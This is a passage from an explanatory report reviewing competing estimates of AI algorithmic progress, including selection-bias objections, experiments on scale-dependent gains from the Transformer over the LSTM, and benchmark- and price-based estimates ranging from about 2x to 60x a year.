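Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers may choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their algorithms are. If teams with better methods also train larger models, the equation counts some of the benefit of those methods as an effect of size, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low; if they use their methods to save compute, it is too high. The bias could be large, and researchers cannot determine its direction from the data because algorithm quality is partly hidden.

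#### Do the gains appear only at large scale?

Experiments posed a more serious challenge. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much extra compute the older version needed to perform as well as the newer one. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes, including the move to the Transformer, gave a 7.9x gain, less than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Including published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76x.

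They then looked for gains that grow with size. Before the Transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token after another. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9x at one level of performance and 29x at a higher one. When they extended this trend to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352x gain. A better balance between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, and Ho's figure is 6.5 times larger.

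Gundlach and colleagues compare their rate of 2.1x a year with Ho's 2.83x. This somewhat overstates the gap, since 22,000-fold growth over eleven years is about 2.5x a year. Their own figure is also uncertain, because the largest model they scaled had 29 million parameters, which meant extrapolating a long way, and because few researchers have studied how best to scale an LSTM.

The finding about scale matters more than the exact total because the reports treat compute and efficiency as separate causes of progress. If much of the efficiency gain depends on growing compute, a shortage of chips or power would slow both. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives one version of the projection for 2017 to 2025. Efficiency rises 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months, if compute grows as it did historically, but 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, if compute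 is held at 1e18 FLOP.

Ho largely accepted this point, with some reservations about details, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He still thinks software improves several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, but considers all such estimates very uncertain. The post gives his own view, which is not necessarily Epoch AI's.

#### Estimates that are much higher

Other researchers have estimated faster algorithmic progress from benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with Google DeepMind researchers, introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models trained with the same recipe, ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so any ability above that line could be counted as algorithmic progress. Among the most efficient models, this progress came to about 9x a year, with estimates from 3x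 to 40x.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gave a still higher estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of ability. Using Epoch's compute data, it finds that this minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. On LessWrong, where the post also appeared, a critic objected that a few compute-heavy models such as Grok 3 drove the result by making the starting point look inefficient. The reply was that ability levels without those models also showed steep declines.

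These figures mostly describe how fast others can match an existing ability, which is easier than reaching it first. Prices give a partial check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year. It then restricted the data to open models, to limit the effect of competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. It attributed the remaining decline, about 3x a year, to algorithms. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this is close to Ho's rate.

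The 3x to 20x projection for 2026 holds if the lower estimates are right. Over three years, 2.1x a year gives a ninefold gain, and 2.7x a year gives just under 20-fold. At 9x a year, the gain would be more than 700-fold. The interim report's range was reasonable for the compute needed to train a leading model, but too low for the compute needed to catch up with one.

### Did compute growth predict ability?

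Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index more than doubled in pace while Epoch AI's growth rate for training compute stayed at 5x. According to Epoch, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If ability depended only on compute, steady exponential growth in compute would have brought steady gains. Compute was a good guide to ability while developers used similar methods, but it could not be used to predict a change in methods.

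Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the faster trend was still continuing in October 2026. He also describes a study by Epoch's David Roodman and Luke Emberson, who found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen about 47% a quarter over three years, or 13x a year. Chips account for little of this, since their performance per dollar has risen only about 1.5x a year. The rest, almost 9x, comes from better algorithms, smaller models and competition between sellers. The rate also varies greatly with the task, and an earlier Epoch AI summary gave declines of 9x to 900x a year for different levels of performance. At the average rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $8 a year later, even if nobody trained a larger model.
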